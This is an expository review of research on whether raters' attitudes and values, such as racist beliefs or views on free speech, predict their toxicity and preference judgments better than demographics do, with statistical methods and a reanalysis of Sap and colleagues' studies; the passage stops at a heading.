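# Measured attitudes and values versus demographics as predictors of rater judgments

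## Raters, their judgments and the ways of describing them

A rater (many papers say "annotator") is a person who labels a text or compares answers from an AI model. A judgment is the label, score or choice that the rater gives to one item. Developers need large numbers of judgments to build chat assistants and filters that flag abusive posts. Raters often disagree, especially about offence, harm and politics. Many researchers have tried to explain the disagreement by raters' race, gender, age or country. Some have also given raters questionnaires about politics, morality, race and free speech, which makes it possible to compare how well raters' beliefs and their group membership predict their judgments.

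### How judgments become a classifier or a reward model

A toxicity classifier takes a text and returns a score for how abusive it is. To build one, a team collects posts, often by searching for suspect keywords, and shows each post to a few raters. The team then merges the raters' labels into a single label and trains a model to predict it from the words of the post. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes one such classifier, Google's Perspective, as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Google is retiring Perspective, and the API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

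A team loses information about disagreement when it merges raters' labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages. Dataset creators settled disagreements by simple majority in 48 of them, brought in extra raters from outside the original pool in 27, and discarded the disputed posts in nine. When teams divide posts among a pool of raters, they usually assign two people to each post and sometimes as many as five. If 30% of a pool would call a certain post toxic, a randomly drawn panel of three will return a "toxic" majority about 22% of the time and a "not toxic" majority the other 78%. Neither label shows that 30% of the pool would call the post toxic, or what those raters have in common.

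Chat assistants go through a related process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these choices the developer fits a reward model, which assigns every answer a number, and then trains the assistant towards answers with high numbers. The usual recipe assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

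$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Fitting means choosing the function r so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for the rater.

Suppose 100 raters compare a blunt answer A with a cautious answer B, and 60 choose A. The fitted gap between the answers is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether all 100 raters were nearly indifferent, each with a 60% chance of picking A, or 60 would always pick A and the other 40 would always pick B. There is little to explain if the raters are indifferent but a great deal if they are firmly divided, in which case the trained assistant leans towards the larger group. A developer cannot distinguish the two cases from one choice per rater, and needs either repeated judgments from the same people or some fact about the raters that predicts which side they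 take.

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement among raters, separate systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. Random variation is common; they cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded choices are not preferences, because people will answer a question on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the wording. When they removed the least consistent raters from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Such inconsistency limits how accurately any fact about a rater can predict that rater's judgments.

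Instructions also affect how much a rater's beliefs show. Some teams give raters a definition to apply, in which case disagreement is mostly error. Others want the rater's own view, which leaves the most room for beliefs to show. For example, the raters behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a paper that presents the Community Alignment dataset of choices between AI answers, were told to rank answers by their personal preferences, values and interests. It is less clear how much beliefs affect judgments when raters have rules to follow. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

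### Two raters who look alike on paper

Two white American women, both aged 45, might read a post demanding to know why there is no white history month. One rates it 5 out of 5 for racism because she takes it as a sneer at Black history, while the other rates it 1 because she thinks it is a fair question. A model given only their race, gender and age must predict the same score for both, so it will be badly wrong about at least one of them. A model also given each woman's view on whether racial discrimination is still a problem in the United States might do better.

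The two women are invented, but the post is close to one that Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed to 641 raters in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, starts from the hypothesis that the same kind of split exists inside minority communities, and that members of one community agree little about whether a text containing such a word is hateful. Xu and Jurgens use an older term, the ecological fallacy, for the general mistake of treating a group's average pattern as though it held for each member.

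### Demographics, ideology, attitudes and values

A demographic category is a group that a rater reports belonging to, such as a race, gender, age group or country. Political ideology is where a rater places themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, and researchers differ on whether to count it as a demographic. An attitude is a rater's view on a particular issue, such as whether platforms should remove offensive posts. A value is a priority that a rater applies across situations, such as tradition or care for others.

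Survey researchers often confuse attitudes with values, as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz complains in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023). He wrote the proposal for the European Social Survey, a recurring poll of European countries. He defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. Several values may underlie one attitude, and people are guided by the trade-off among those values. In his example, going to church may serve tradition and conformity at the expense of pleasure and novelty.

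In another of his examples, a person who names free speech as the most important goal for society is probably open-minded and tolerant, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. A question about free speech would group two such raters together, although they might judge a racist post quite differently. However, a rater judges one post at a time, and an attitude towards that kind of post is much more closely related to the judgment than a general priority is. Attitudes should therefore predict judgments better on the topic they concern, and values should carry over better to other topics, but this expectation needs to be checked against evidence.

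Papers do not use terms such as "attitude" and "value" consistently. Sap and colleagues call all seven of their scales attitudes, but for two of them, traditionalism and altruism, raters said how important certain things were as guiding principles in their lives, which is how Schwartz measures values. A third, empathy, is closer to a personality trait.

Raters' values are also not independent of their demographics. Schwartz attributes people's values partly to inborn temperament and partly to experience, including experiences they share because of their age, gender, education or occupation. A rater's age group may therefore predict some of the same judgments as a value does, so a fair comparison has to measure how much the value adds to the prediction.

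Ideology, attitudes and values count as measured only if they come from the rater's own answers to a questionnaire. A language model can instead read some of a rater's past judgments and write a description of that person's values. Such a description may predict further judgments very well, but it is based on the rater's earlier judgments, so its success is weak evidence for giving raters a questionnaire.

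### Preference types

A preference type is a group of raters whose judgments a single shared reward function can model. If the 100 raters above really were two firm camps, the 60 would be one type and the 40 another, each with its own r. A developer can look for types using only the judgments, by fitting a mixture of several reward functions instead of one. This works best with many judgments from each person, which cost money to collect and which a new user of a chat assistant has not yet provided. In Community Alignment, which has 3,603 raters in five countries, the median rater completed 26 conversations.

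If a short set of questions about raters tracked the types, a developer could place a newcomer before seeing any of that person's choices, and could check whether a panel was missing a type altogether. Researchers who want representative panels already rely on demographics for this. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), for example, describes a method that uses raters' demographic attributes to decide how preference data enter training. This is sensible if types follow demographic lines, but if they follow values, a panel can match the census on race, gender and age and still have too many raters of one type. This is a practical risk because the pools from which researchers recruit are already unbalanced. Sap and colleagues note that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lean liberal. Even after they screened recruits for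 political diversity, their sample was 59% liberal and 29% conservative.

### The main questionnaires

Asking someone's age takes one question, but measuring attitudes and values takes longer, and people can more easily misreport them slightly. The Modern Racism Scale and the scales on speech measure attitudes, while the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Portrait Values Questionnaire come closer to measuring values.

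Respondents to McConahay's Modern Racism Scale (1986) agree or disagree with statements about Black Americans, such as that they no longer face discrimination. McConahay thought people would answer candidly because every prejudiced answer also has a racially neutral excuse. But in one of the four studies in *Variability in Automatic Activation as an Unobtrusive Measure of Racial Attitudes*, Fazio, Jackson and colleagues (1995) showed that the scale is reactive, meaning that people's awareness of what it measures can alter their answers. Sap and colleagues used five of the scale's items and changed the references to Black people to "racial minorities".

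Cowan and Khatchadourian's scales, from the early 2000s, measure attitudes to speech itself. Respondents say, for example, whether people should be free to voice things that others find offensive (the free speech scale) and whether offensive language damages minorities (the harm scale). Sap and colleagues used a version with five items on free speech and three on harm, each answered from 1 to 5. Some of the items are close to the rating task. Agreeing that offensive language harms minorities, for instance, is already a step towards rating a racist post as offensive.

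The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to different moral concerns. The 30-item version covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether somebody suffered emotionally, is to right and wrong. In the other half, they agree or disagree with moral statements. Its successor, MFQ-2, has 36 items and splits fairness into equality (people should receive the same) and proportionality (people should receive what they earn). Respondents rate how well each statement fits their opinions, for instance that it is a virtue to look after those who have suffered.

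Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it important to keep up family or religious customs, and mark how much they resemble each person. Schwartz wanted the questionnaire to be easier than his earlier Value Survey, a list of 56 abstract values that people with little schooling found hard to rate. The European Social Survey version has 21 descriptions.

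Long questionnaires are a burden on raters who are also working through hundreds of posts. For a larger study with 173 raters, Sap and colleagues cut each of their seven scales to the one item that had correlated best with toxicity ratings in their first study. But a single item is a noisier measure than a full scale, and choosing it by its correlation with the ratings favours items that resemble the rating task.

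### What datasets record about raters

Wang and colleagues examined 135 hate speech datasets and found that 78 report no rater demographics. Age and gender each appear in 33, language in 32, education in 18 and political leaning in only three. The survey covers mainly public datasets, so companies may hold more rater data privately, but outside researchers cannot test a predictor that was never recorded.

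Attitudes and values are recorded somewhat more often in disaggregated datasets, which keep each rater's judgments instead of merging them into one label. Xu and Jurgens list 24 such datasets that include some information about the raters. Eight record political ideology, party or vote. Only four record attitudes or moral values: the data of Sap and colleagues; D3CODE, on offensive language across 21 countries, with scores on moral foundations; a dataset on online gender-based violence, with social psychology surveys; and the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. iNews is a fifth if trust in the news counts as an attitude. Xu and Jurgens selected the 24 because they had rater information, so four in 24 overstates how often the field records attitudes or values.

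None of the four consists of choices between AI answers, which developers use to fit reward models, but two other datasets on the list, PRISM and Community Alignment, do. For Community Alignment, Xu and Jurgens list country, language, age, gender and education. For PRISM, they list a longer set that includes religion, marital status and familiarity with language models, but no scale of attitudes or values.

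Companies disclose even less. The developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022, according to an analysis by Chalkidis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement in preference data. Google's account of its Gemini models is typical of what companies still report. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that the Gemini team said it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether this applied to the people who chose between Gemini's answers.

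## How to test whether one description of raters predicts better than another

A researcher who has recorded both the demographics and the attitudes of the same raters can compare the two in several ways, which may give different answers. The simplest is to measure how strongly each is associated with the judgments on its own. Measuring how much each adds to predictions based on the other is more informative. An even more demanding comparison is to test which one improves predictions for raters whose data were not used to build the model.

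### The size of a single association

Pearson's r measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of variance in one quantity that the other explains, so an attitude scale that correlates at 0.30 with toxicity ratings explains 9% of their variance. For a two-way category such as gender, researchers often report Cohen's d instead, which is the gap between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation within the groups. To compare a category's d with an attitude's r, one has to convert it:

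$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + a}}, \qquad a = \frac{(n_1 + n_2)^2}{n_1 n_2}$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of raters in the two groups. If the groups are equal in size, a is 4, and a gap of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50) becomes an r of 0.24, or 6% of the variance. If one group makes up a tenth of the raters, a is 11.1 and the same gap becomes an r of 0.15, or 2%. The groups differ as much as before, but group membership explains less of the variance because one group is small. A low r for race may therefore mean only that the pool had few Black raters.

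Pustejovsky (2013), in *Converting from d to r to z*, warns that the right conversion depends on how a study formed its groups. The formula above gives the correlation with the category itself, which is appropriate for gender. But a researcher may measure ideology on a scale and then cut the scale into groups. Comparing the liberal half with the conservative half gives a smaller r than the full scale would, while dropping the moderates and comparing only the two ends gives a larger one. In one of Pustejovsky's examples, researchers studying working memory compared the top and bottom quarters of 138 people and found a d of 1.02. The formula converts this to an r of 0.45, but the correlation across the full range of people would be about 0.38, assuming normally distributed scores.

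Even a correctly converted r doesn't show whether a predictor improves predictions when used alongside others. Attitudes to race might correlate strongly with toxicity ratings only because liberals and conservatives differ on both. A single question about ideology would then predict the ratings just as well.

### What one predictor adds to another

In a hypothetical study, 600 raters each score 50 posts for toxicity. Demographics alone explain 2% of the variance in the scores, attitudes alone explain 10%, and the two together explain 11%. Adding attitudes to a model with demographics therefore raises the explained variance by nine percentage points, while adding demographics to a model with attitudes raises it by one. Researchers call this gain incremental prediction and measure it by fitting nested models, in which the larger model has all the predictors of the smaller one plus others.

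The usual form for this kind of data is a mixed-effects model:

$$y_{ij} = b_0 + b_1 D_i + b_2 A_i + u_i + v_j + e_{ij}$$

The left side is the score that rater i gives to post j. On the right, b₀ is an overall average, Dᵢ is the rater's demographics, Aᵢ is the rater's attitudes, and b₁ and b₂ are how much the score rises with Dᵢ and Aᵢ. The random intercept for the rater, uᵢ, is that person's general tendency to score higher or lower than Dᵢ and Aᵢ would predict. The random intercept for the post, vⱼ, is included because some posts get high scores from nearly everyone. The error term, e, is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain.

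Without the rater intercept, the model treats 50 scores from one person as if they came from 50 people. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) showed the effect of this on POPQUORN, a dataset of about 13,000 offensiveness ratings from about 260 raters. They refitted an earlier analysis by Pei and Jurgens that had an intercept for each comment but none for each rater. In that form, 14 of the 16 coefficients for gender, race, age and education were statistically significant. When Maurer and colleagues added rater intercepts, none were. The coefficients hardly changed. On a five-point scale, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than the comparison group in the first model and 0.19 points higher in the second, but the standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160. With only about 260 raters, the data fit both a true gap of zero and a gap of half a point, so the loss of significance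 does not show that the groups agree.

The percentages also depend on which variance they are a share of. A general fact about a rater, entered as in the equation above, shifts all of that rater's scores by the same amount, so it cannot explain why one post scores higher than another. If differences between posts made up half of the variance in the invented study, and stable differences between raters a fifth, then attitudes that explain 10% of the total would account for half of the variance that such a fact could explain. Other papers may report a share of only the variance between raters, and 10% of that would be a much smaller effect. The equation also misses any group that scores one kind of post higher and another kind lower, because the two effects cancel out. To detect this pattern, a researcher has to add an interaction between the group and the kind of post.

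The nine-point gain supports the claim that, among these 600 people, attitudes are associated with differences in scoring that the recorded demographics do not capture, but it does not show that attitudes would predict other people's scores. A model can also gain explained variance by chance. With 260 raters, 16 predictors made of random numbers would on average "explain" about 6% of the differences in the raters' average scores. A statistical test can allow for this, but trying the model on new people is more convincing.

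### Usable information about new raters

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, set out a way to do this. They divide the raters at random into two halves, and take two copies of the same language model. They train one copy to predict the first half's judgments from the item alone, and the other to predict them from the item together with a description of the rater. Then they use both copies to predict the judgments of the second half, whose raters appear nowhere in the training data. The usable information in the description is the amount by which it reduces the prediction loss:

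$$I(g(R) \to Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, g(R))$$

Y is the judgment, X is the item and R is the rater. The function g turns a rater into a description, such as a list of demographics or a set of questionnaire answers. H is the lowest average loss that this kind of model can reach with the information after the bar. For a single judgment, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose a model without a description puts the chance of a "toxic" label at 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If adding a description raises that chance to 80%, the loss falls to 0.22 when the rater says "toxic" but rises to 1.61 when the rater says "not toxic". A description therefore does badly on this test if it makes the model confident in wrong predictions.

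The idea goes back to Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In Shannon's classical theory, an encrypted message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, even though an observer who cannot break the code cannot use it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family of models that the observer can use. For raters, this means that the result depends on the model as well as on the description. A language model may extract more usable information from an answer written as a sentence than from the same answer written as "Q7 = 5". The measure is related to the previous test, since Xu and colleagues show that explained variance in a linear regression is a special case of it, apart from a scaling factor.

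If the raters in the invented study also marked each post as toxic or not, the loss on new raters might be 0.650 with no description, 0.645 with demographics and 0.620 with attitudes. Demographics would then provide 0.005 units of usable information and attitudes 0.030, six times as much. The units are nats if the logarithm is natural and bits if it has base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so readers need to know which unit each paper uses before comparing figures.

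These numbers support a stronger conclusion than the 10% did, namely that attitudes are the better description for new raters from the same pool, with this model and this kind of post. But neither description improves the predictions much. A loss of 0.650 corresponds to a typical probability of 52.2% for the label the rater chose, which rises to 52.5% with demographics and 53.8% with attitudes. Tossing a coin would give 50%. Testing whether demographics add anything to attitudes requires another model that uses both.

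The test should hold out whole raters, not just some of their judgments. There may be only one 45-year-old Hindu woman with a doctorate in the pool, and a model trained on some of her judgments can use her demographics to identify her and predict the rest. Questionnaire answers can identify raters even more precisely, because seven questions with five possible answers each allow 78,125 combinations. Splitting the data by judgment would therefore exaggerate the predictive power of attitudes more than that of demographics.

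The test can also understate how much a description helps. In theory usable information cannot be negative, because a model could always ignore the description, but an estimate from a limited number of raters can be. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, found the measure very sensitive to overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training data. They trained four models for ten rounds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth round the estimates had dropped to their lowest point, although accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The probability the models gave to right answers had fallen well before their accuracy did. A long attitude questionnaire gives a model more accidents to learn than three demographic questions do, so with few raters the test may understate how well attitudes predict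 judgments. Sorensen and colleagues trained for a single round, repeated the split five times, and gave less weight to their two datasets with fewer than 10,000 judgments.

### Scale length, measurement error and averaging

An attitude score may predict better than a demographic category partly because it has more possible values, not because of what it measures. A two-way category has only two values, while a questionnaire with ten questions, each answered from 1 to 5, can give 41 different totals. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, calculated that splitting normally distributed scores into two groups at the mean reduces a correlation to 0.798 of its original size and the explained variance to 0.637. A correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.32. Statistical power falls about as much as it would if the researcher discarded 36%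 of the sample, and splitting the scores further from the mean causes a larger loss.

MacCallum and colleagues think there is rarely a good reason to cut a scale this way, but it is a useful extra check here. If the attitudes in the invented study came from a single scale, cutting it at the mean would reduce the share they explain from 10% to about 6.4%, still three times what demographics explain. The finer grain would then account for only part of the attitudes' advantage. It is fairer to improve the demographics, for instance by recording age in years and letting the model combine categories.

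Measurement error works against attitudes. The reliability of a scale is the share of variance in its scores that comes from the thing it measures, the rest being noise. Noise in either the predictor or the judgment weakens the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{predictor}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{judgment}}}$$

If the judgments had no noise, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.47 with a scale of reliability 0.9, and as 0.35 with one of reliability 0.5. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, put the reliability of a typical single question in psychology at about 0.4, which would reduce the 0.50 to 0.32. Cutting each scale to one question, as Sap and colleagues did for their larger study, therefore weakens the correlations measured.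 People rarely make mistakes about their own age or gender, so correlations with demographics shrink much less. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the scale's reliability gives an estimate of what a perfect questionnaire would achieve, but a developer has to work with the imperfect one.

Measurement noise can also make a predictor seem to add information when it doesn't. Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both go up in hot weather. In their simulation, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, as it should, but controlling for people's own ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. Collecting more data makes this kind of error more likely. In one scenario with 3,000 people and a reliability of 0.4, a standard test gave a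 false positive for the extra predictor 48% of the time. With 30,000 people, it did so 76% of the time, even though the correlations were weaker.

It is fairly safe to say that adding attitudes to demographics improves predictions of raters' judgments by nine points, because age and gender are easy to record accurately. The claim that demographics add one point to attitudes is much weaker, since demographics may reflect part of the attitude that the questionnaire missed. Even the nine-point improvement applies only to demographics as recorded. A ticked box for race is a crude measure of a person's experience, and with a better measure, attitudes might add less.

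Correlations also grow when researchers average each rater's judgments. Suppose that, after removing differences between posts, a rater's stable tendency accounts for a quarter of the variance in single judgments, and that an attitude correlates at 0.50 with this tendency. The attitude will correlate at 0.25 with single judgments but at 0.47 with each rater's average over 20 judgments, because averaging cancels most of the noise. The explained variance rises from 6% to 22%. Averaging raises the correlations of demographics by the same factor, so it does not change which predictor is stronger within a study. But comparing an attitude's r for averages in one paper with a demographic category's r for single judgments in another is misleading.

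### When the questionnaire resembles the rating task

Predictor-judgment overlap occurs when a questionnaire item measures nearly the same thing as the rating it is supposed to predict. Kumar and colleagues' dataset of social media comments, one of four that Maurer and colleagues analysed, is an extreme case. Raters scored comments for toxicity and also answered whether they were fine with seeing each comment and whether it should be removed. These answers predicted the toxicity scores better than anything else about the raters, which is unsurprising because wanting a comment removed is already close to rating it as toxic.

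General questions, such as those on the harm scale, overlap less with the task, and questions about family customs barely overlap with it. There is no obvious point at which a question becomes too close to the task. Format can add to the overlap, since people who favour the ends of a five-point scale may do so in both the questionnaire and their ratings. Timing can also add to it if raters who have just marked 50 posts as harmless try to give consistent answers about harm.

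Testing on held-out raters does not remove the overlap between the attitude questions and the rating task, because the new raters answer the same near-duplicate questions. A researcher can instead drop the questions closest to the task and measure how much of the predictive advantage remains, or test the scale on judgments about another topic. Asking the questions weeks before the rating task would reduce the effect of raters trying to keep their answers consistent. If a developer only wants to predict how a new rater will judge racist posts, asking about racist posts may still be the cheapest way, though this is closer to collecting a few judgments in advance than to showing that values explain them.

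### When group membership acts through attitudes

Group membership may affect a person's judgments partly through their attitudes. For instance, people in one group may rate racist posts as more toxic because experiencing more racial abuse has led them to think it more harmful. The attitude then mediates the effect of the group. Although the difference between the groups is real, the attitude will nearly always predict judgments better than group membership does, because members of the same group differ in their attitudes and the attitude is closer to the judgment in the causal chain.

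In the invented study, the extra percentage point of variance that demographics seemed to explain could be due entirely to a poor questionnaire. Suppose two groups of equal size differ only in an attitude that correlates at 0.28 with group membership and at 0.50 with the scores. Group membership then correlates with the scores at 0.28 × 0.50, or 0.14, and explains 2% of the variance. If the attitude were measured perfectly, it would explain 25% and the group would add nothing. If it were measured by a single question of reliability 0.4, it would explain 10%, and the two together would explain 10.7%. These results nearly match the study's 2%, 10% and 11%, although the group has no effect of its own.

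In the same example, the average scores of the two groups differ by 0.28 standard deviations. A team that recruited from only one group would get noticeably different labels, even though adding group membership to a model with a good measure of the attitude would not improve its predictions. Who does the rating can therefore matter even when demographics add nothing once we know attitudes. A team could balance its panel on the attitude instead of demographics, but it would need to know how common that attitude is in the population it wants to represent, and a census doesn't record views on offensive speech as it does age and race.

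A single survey cannot establish that raters' attitudes influence their judgments. Region or education might shape both, or rating hundreds of hateful posts might change what a person says about free speech, and either would produce the same correlations. The difference doesn't matter for choosing a predictor as long as new raters resemble the old ones, but it does when a developer moves to another country or another kind of text, where the link between group and attitude may be weaker or even reversed.

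## Beliefs about race, free speech and women as predictors of toxicity ratings

In two studies on Mechanical Turk, Sap and colleagues recorded the demographics and attitudes of American raters. In the first, 641 people each rated the same 15 posts. Five were hostile to Black people but used no slurs, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearwords. In one hostile post, the writer describes a dislike of Black doctors as a preference. One of the vulgar posts only complains about mosquito bites. Three research assistants checked a longer list of candidates, and the team kept only posts on which all three agreed.

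Raters said how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The team averaged the first two answers into an offensiveness score. The raters then filled in seven attitude scales and finally gave their demographics. The scales measure racist beliefs, support for the freedom of offensive speech, belief in the harm of hate speech, traditionalism, language purism, empathy and altruism. The team wrote their own scale for language purism, which is the belief that there is a correct way to use English. The altruism scale has only two items, on social justice and equality of opportunity.

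### Ratings of anti-Black posts

The table shows how each characteristic related to raters' average ratings of the five anti-Black posts. A minus sign means that people who scored higher on the scale, or were more conservative, gave lower ratings.

| Rater characteristic | r with offensiveness ratings | Variance explained | r with racism ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | -0.513 | 26.3% | -0.574 |
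| Harm of hate speech | 0.451 | 20.3% | 0.528 |
| Freedom of offensive speech | -0.394 | 15.5% | -0.467 |
| Altruism | 0.380 | 14.4% | 0.441 |
| Politics (conservative) | -0.374 | 14.0% | -0.441 |
| Empathy | 0.285 | 8.1% | 0.286 |
| Traditionalism | -0.206 | 4.2% | -0.237 |
| Gender (women higher) | 0.16 (d = 0.321) | 2.5% | 0.17 (d = 0.341) |
| Language purism | -0.154 | 2.4% | -0.167 |
| Race (Black raters higher) | 0.10 (d = 0.301) | 1.0% | not significant |

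The paper reports the gender and race effects only as d. Their r values, and all the percentages, were calculated for this report from the paper's figures, using the conversion formula in the previous section and the sample's make-up (54% women and 45% men, 13% Black and 85% white).

The racist beliefs scale alone explains about ten times as much of the variance in offensiveness as gender does, and about 25 times as much as race. The small number of Black raters accounts for little of the difference between the scale and race, because the same gap between the groups would have explained only 2.2% of the variance if half the sample had been Black. Chance is not a good explanation either. With about 83 Black raters, the 95% confidence interval for the race gap runs roughly from d = 0.07 to d = 0.53, and even the upper limit would explain only 3% of the variance. The lower limit for racist beliefs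 is about 21%.

The percentages would all be lower for single ratings, because each rater's score is an average over five posts. Recruitment probably also raised some of the percentages. A screening survey let in Black workers, white liberals and white conservatives, but not white moderates. This widened the spread of political views and therefore of racist beliefs, which correlated at 0.703 with conservatism. The survey's title mentioned free speech in some rounds and hate speech in others, which may have attracted people with firm opinions on the subject. The scales on race and speech would probably predict less well in an ordinary pool of raters, though their percentages here are far above 2.5%.

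### The best predictor changes with the kind of post

Raters who scored high on racist beliefs gave the posts in African American English slightly higher racism ratings (r = 0.089), although the correlation explains less than 1% of the variance. Sap and colleagues suggest that such raters may regard any reference to race as racist, and treat the dialect as such a reference. None of the seven scales significantly predicted how offensive raters found these posts.

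Raters' race had no significant effect on ratings of the dialect posts. The team had expected white raters to find them more offensive than Black raters did. The gap in offensiveness ratings was d = 0.14, with a 95% interval of roughly -0.09 to 0.37, so the true gap could be as large as the one for anti-Black posts.

For the vulgar posts, traditionalism was the best predictor of offensiveness ratings (r = 0.252), explaining 6.4% of the variance. Conservatism (r = 0.171) and language purism (r = 0.106) were weaker predictors. The scales on race and speech had no significant association with these ratings, and neither did the raters' gender or race.

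Giving each rater a single strictness score would obscure these reversals. Someone high in traditionalism tends to rate swearing as more offensive than other people do and racist posts as less offensive, so an average over all 15 posts would hide much of the difference between that person and other raters. Rater attitudes are therefore of limited use to a model that doesn't also account for the type of post.

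### More posts and fewer raters

The second study was closer to an ordinary labelling project. In it, 173 raters supplied 3,171 ratings of 571 posts from existing datasets. The team aimed for six ratings of each post: two from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black raters. They shortened each attitude scale to one question.

The associations were much weaker. Raters with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (coefficient -0.131) and less racist (-0.185), while those who believed more strongly in the harm of hate speech rated them as more racist (0.154). The associations between belief in the harm of hate speech and offensiveness ratings, and between free speech beliefs and racism ratings, narrowly missed significance. For posts in African American English, conservatism (0.143) and traditionalism (0.137) were associated with higher offensiveness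 ratings. The largest coefficient (0.465) was for posts in African American English that contained a reclaimed slur, which more conservative raters scored as more racist.

Using one-question scales, analyzing single ratings instead of averages, and fitting an intercept for each rater but none for each post would all have shrunk the coefficients, even if the raters' attitudes mattered just as much. The raters also averaged fewer than four ratings of anti-Black posts each.

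Gender and race did not significantly predict ratings for any kind of post. However, the study had only about 35 Black raters, too few to reliably detect a racial gap of the size found in the first study. It is therefore stronger evidence that attitudes still predict some ratings under realistic conditions than that demographics do not.

Sap and colleagues also tested whose ratings of these posts Google's Perspective classifier resembled. They split the raters at the mean of each scale and correlated Perspective's toxicity scores with the ratings from each half. On anti-Black posts, the correlation with racism ratings was 0.29 for raters high in racist beliefs and 0.17 for raters low in them (p = 0.056). They conclude that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as the high scorers do.

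The correlations do not support that reading, because they measure whether two sets of scores rank the posts similarly, not how high the scores are. A classifier that gave every anti-Black post a very high score could produce the same result. The comparison was also one of 80 (ten rater characteristics, four kinds of post and two kinds of rating). Twenty of these had p-values below 0.1, and chance alone would produce about eight. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but a p-value of 0.056 is not enough to show that this is one of them. In the largest difference, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with women's racism ratings of posts in African American English than with men's, by 0.22, although gender had not predicted the ratings themselves. The team calls this part of the work a pilot.

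### Attitudes and demographics in the same model

Neither study tested attitudes and demographics together. The full results in the paper's appendices report associations one at a time, and each regression in the second study includes only one attitude or identity. Since racist beliefs and conservatism correlate at 0.703, the racism scale might measure little more than political leaning.

However, the paper publishes the correlations among the predictors in the first study, which are enough to roughly estimate what a joint linear model of the offensiveness ratings would have shown. The figures below are again new calculations, not results from the paper. They treat race, gender and politics as uncorrelated with one another because the paper found no significant correlations among them.

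| Predictors in the model | Variance in offensiveness ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Gender and race | 3.5% |
| Gender, race and politics | 17.5% |
| Racist beliefs | 26.3% |
| Racist beliefs, gender and race | 27.1% |
| Racist beliefs, gender, race and politics | 27.2% |

Racist beliefs add nearly 24 percentage points to gender and race, and nearly ten to gender, race and politics combined. Gender, race and politics together add less than one point to racist beliefs. The racism scale therefore captures more than a rater's politics, at least for these five posts. The gain of nearly ten points may be an overestimate if the question about politics was a noisy measure.

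The association between race and offensiveness ratings almost disappears once the model includes racist beliefs. Black raters scored lower on the racism scale (r = -0.191), and the difference is roughly enough to account for their higher offensiveness ratings. We would expect this if group membership affects ratings through attitudes, although the racial gap in ratings is uncertain.

The scales also overlap. Belief in the harm of hate speech explains 20.3% of the variance alone, but adds only about 1.5 percentage points to what racist beliefs explain. Support for free speech explains 15.5% alone and adds about the same. A developer predicting ratings of posts like these would gain very little by asking about all three.

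### Does a racism scale only repeat the racism rating?

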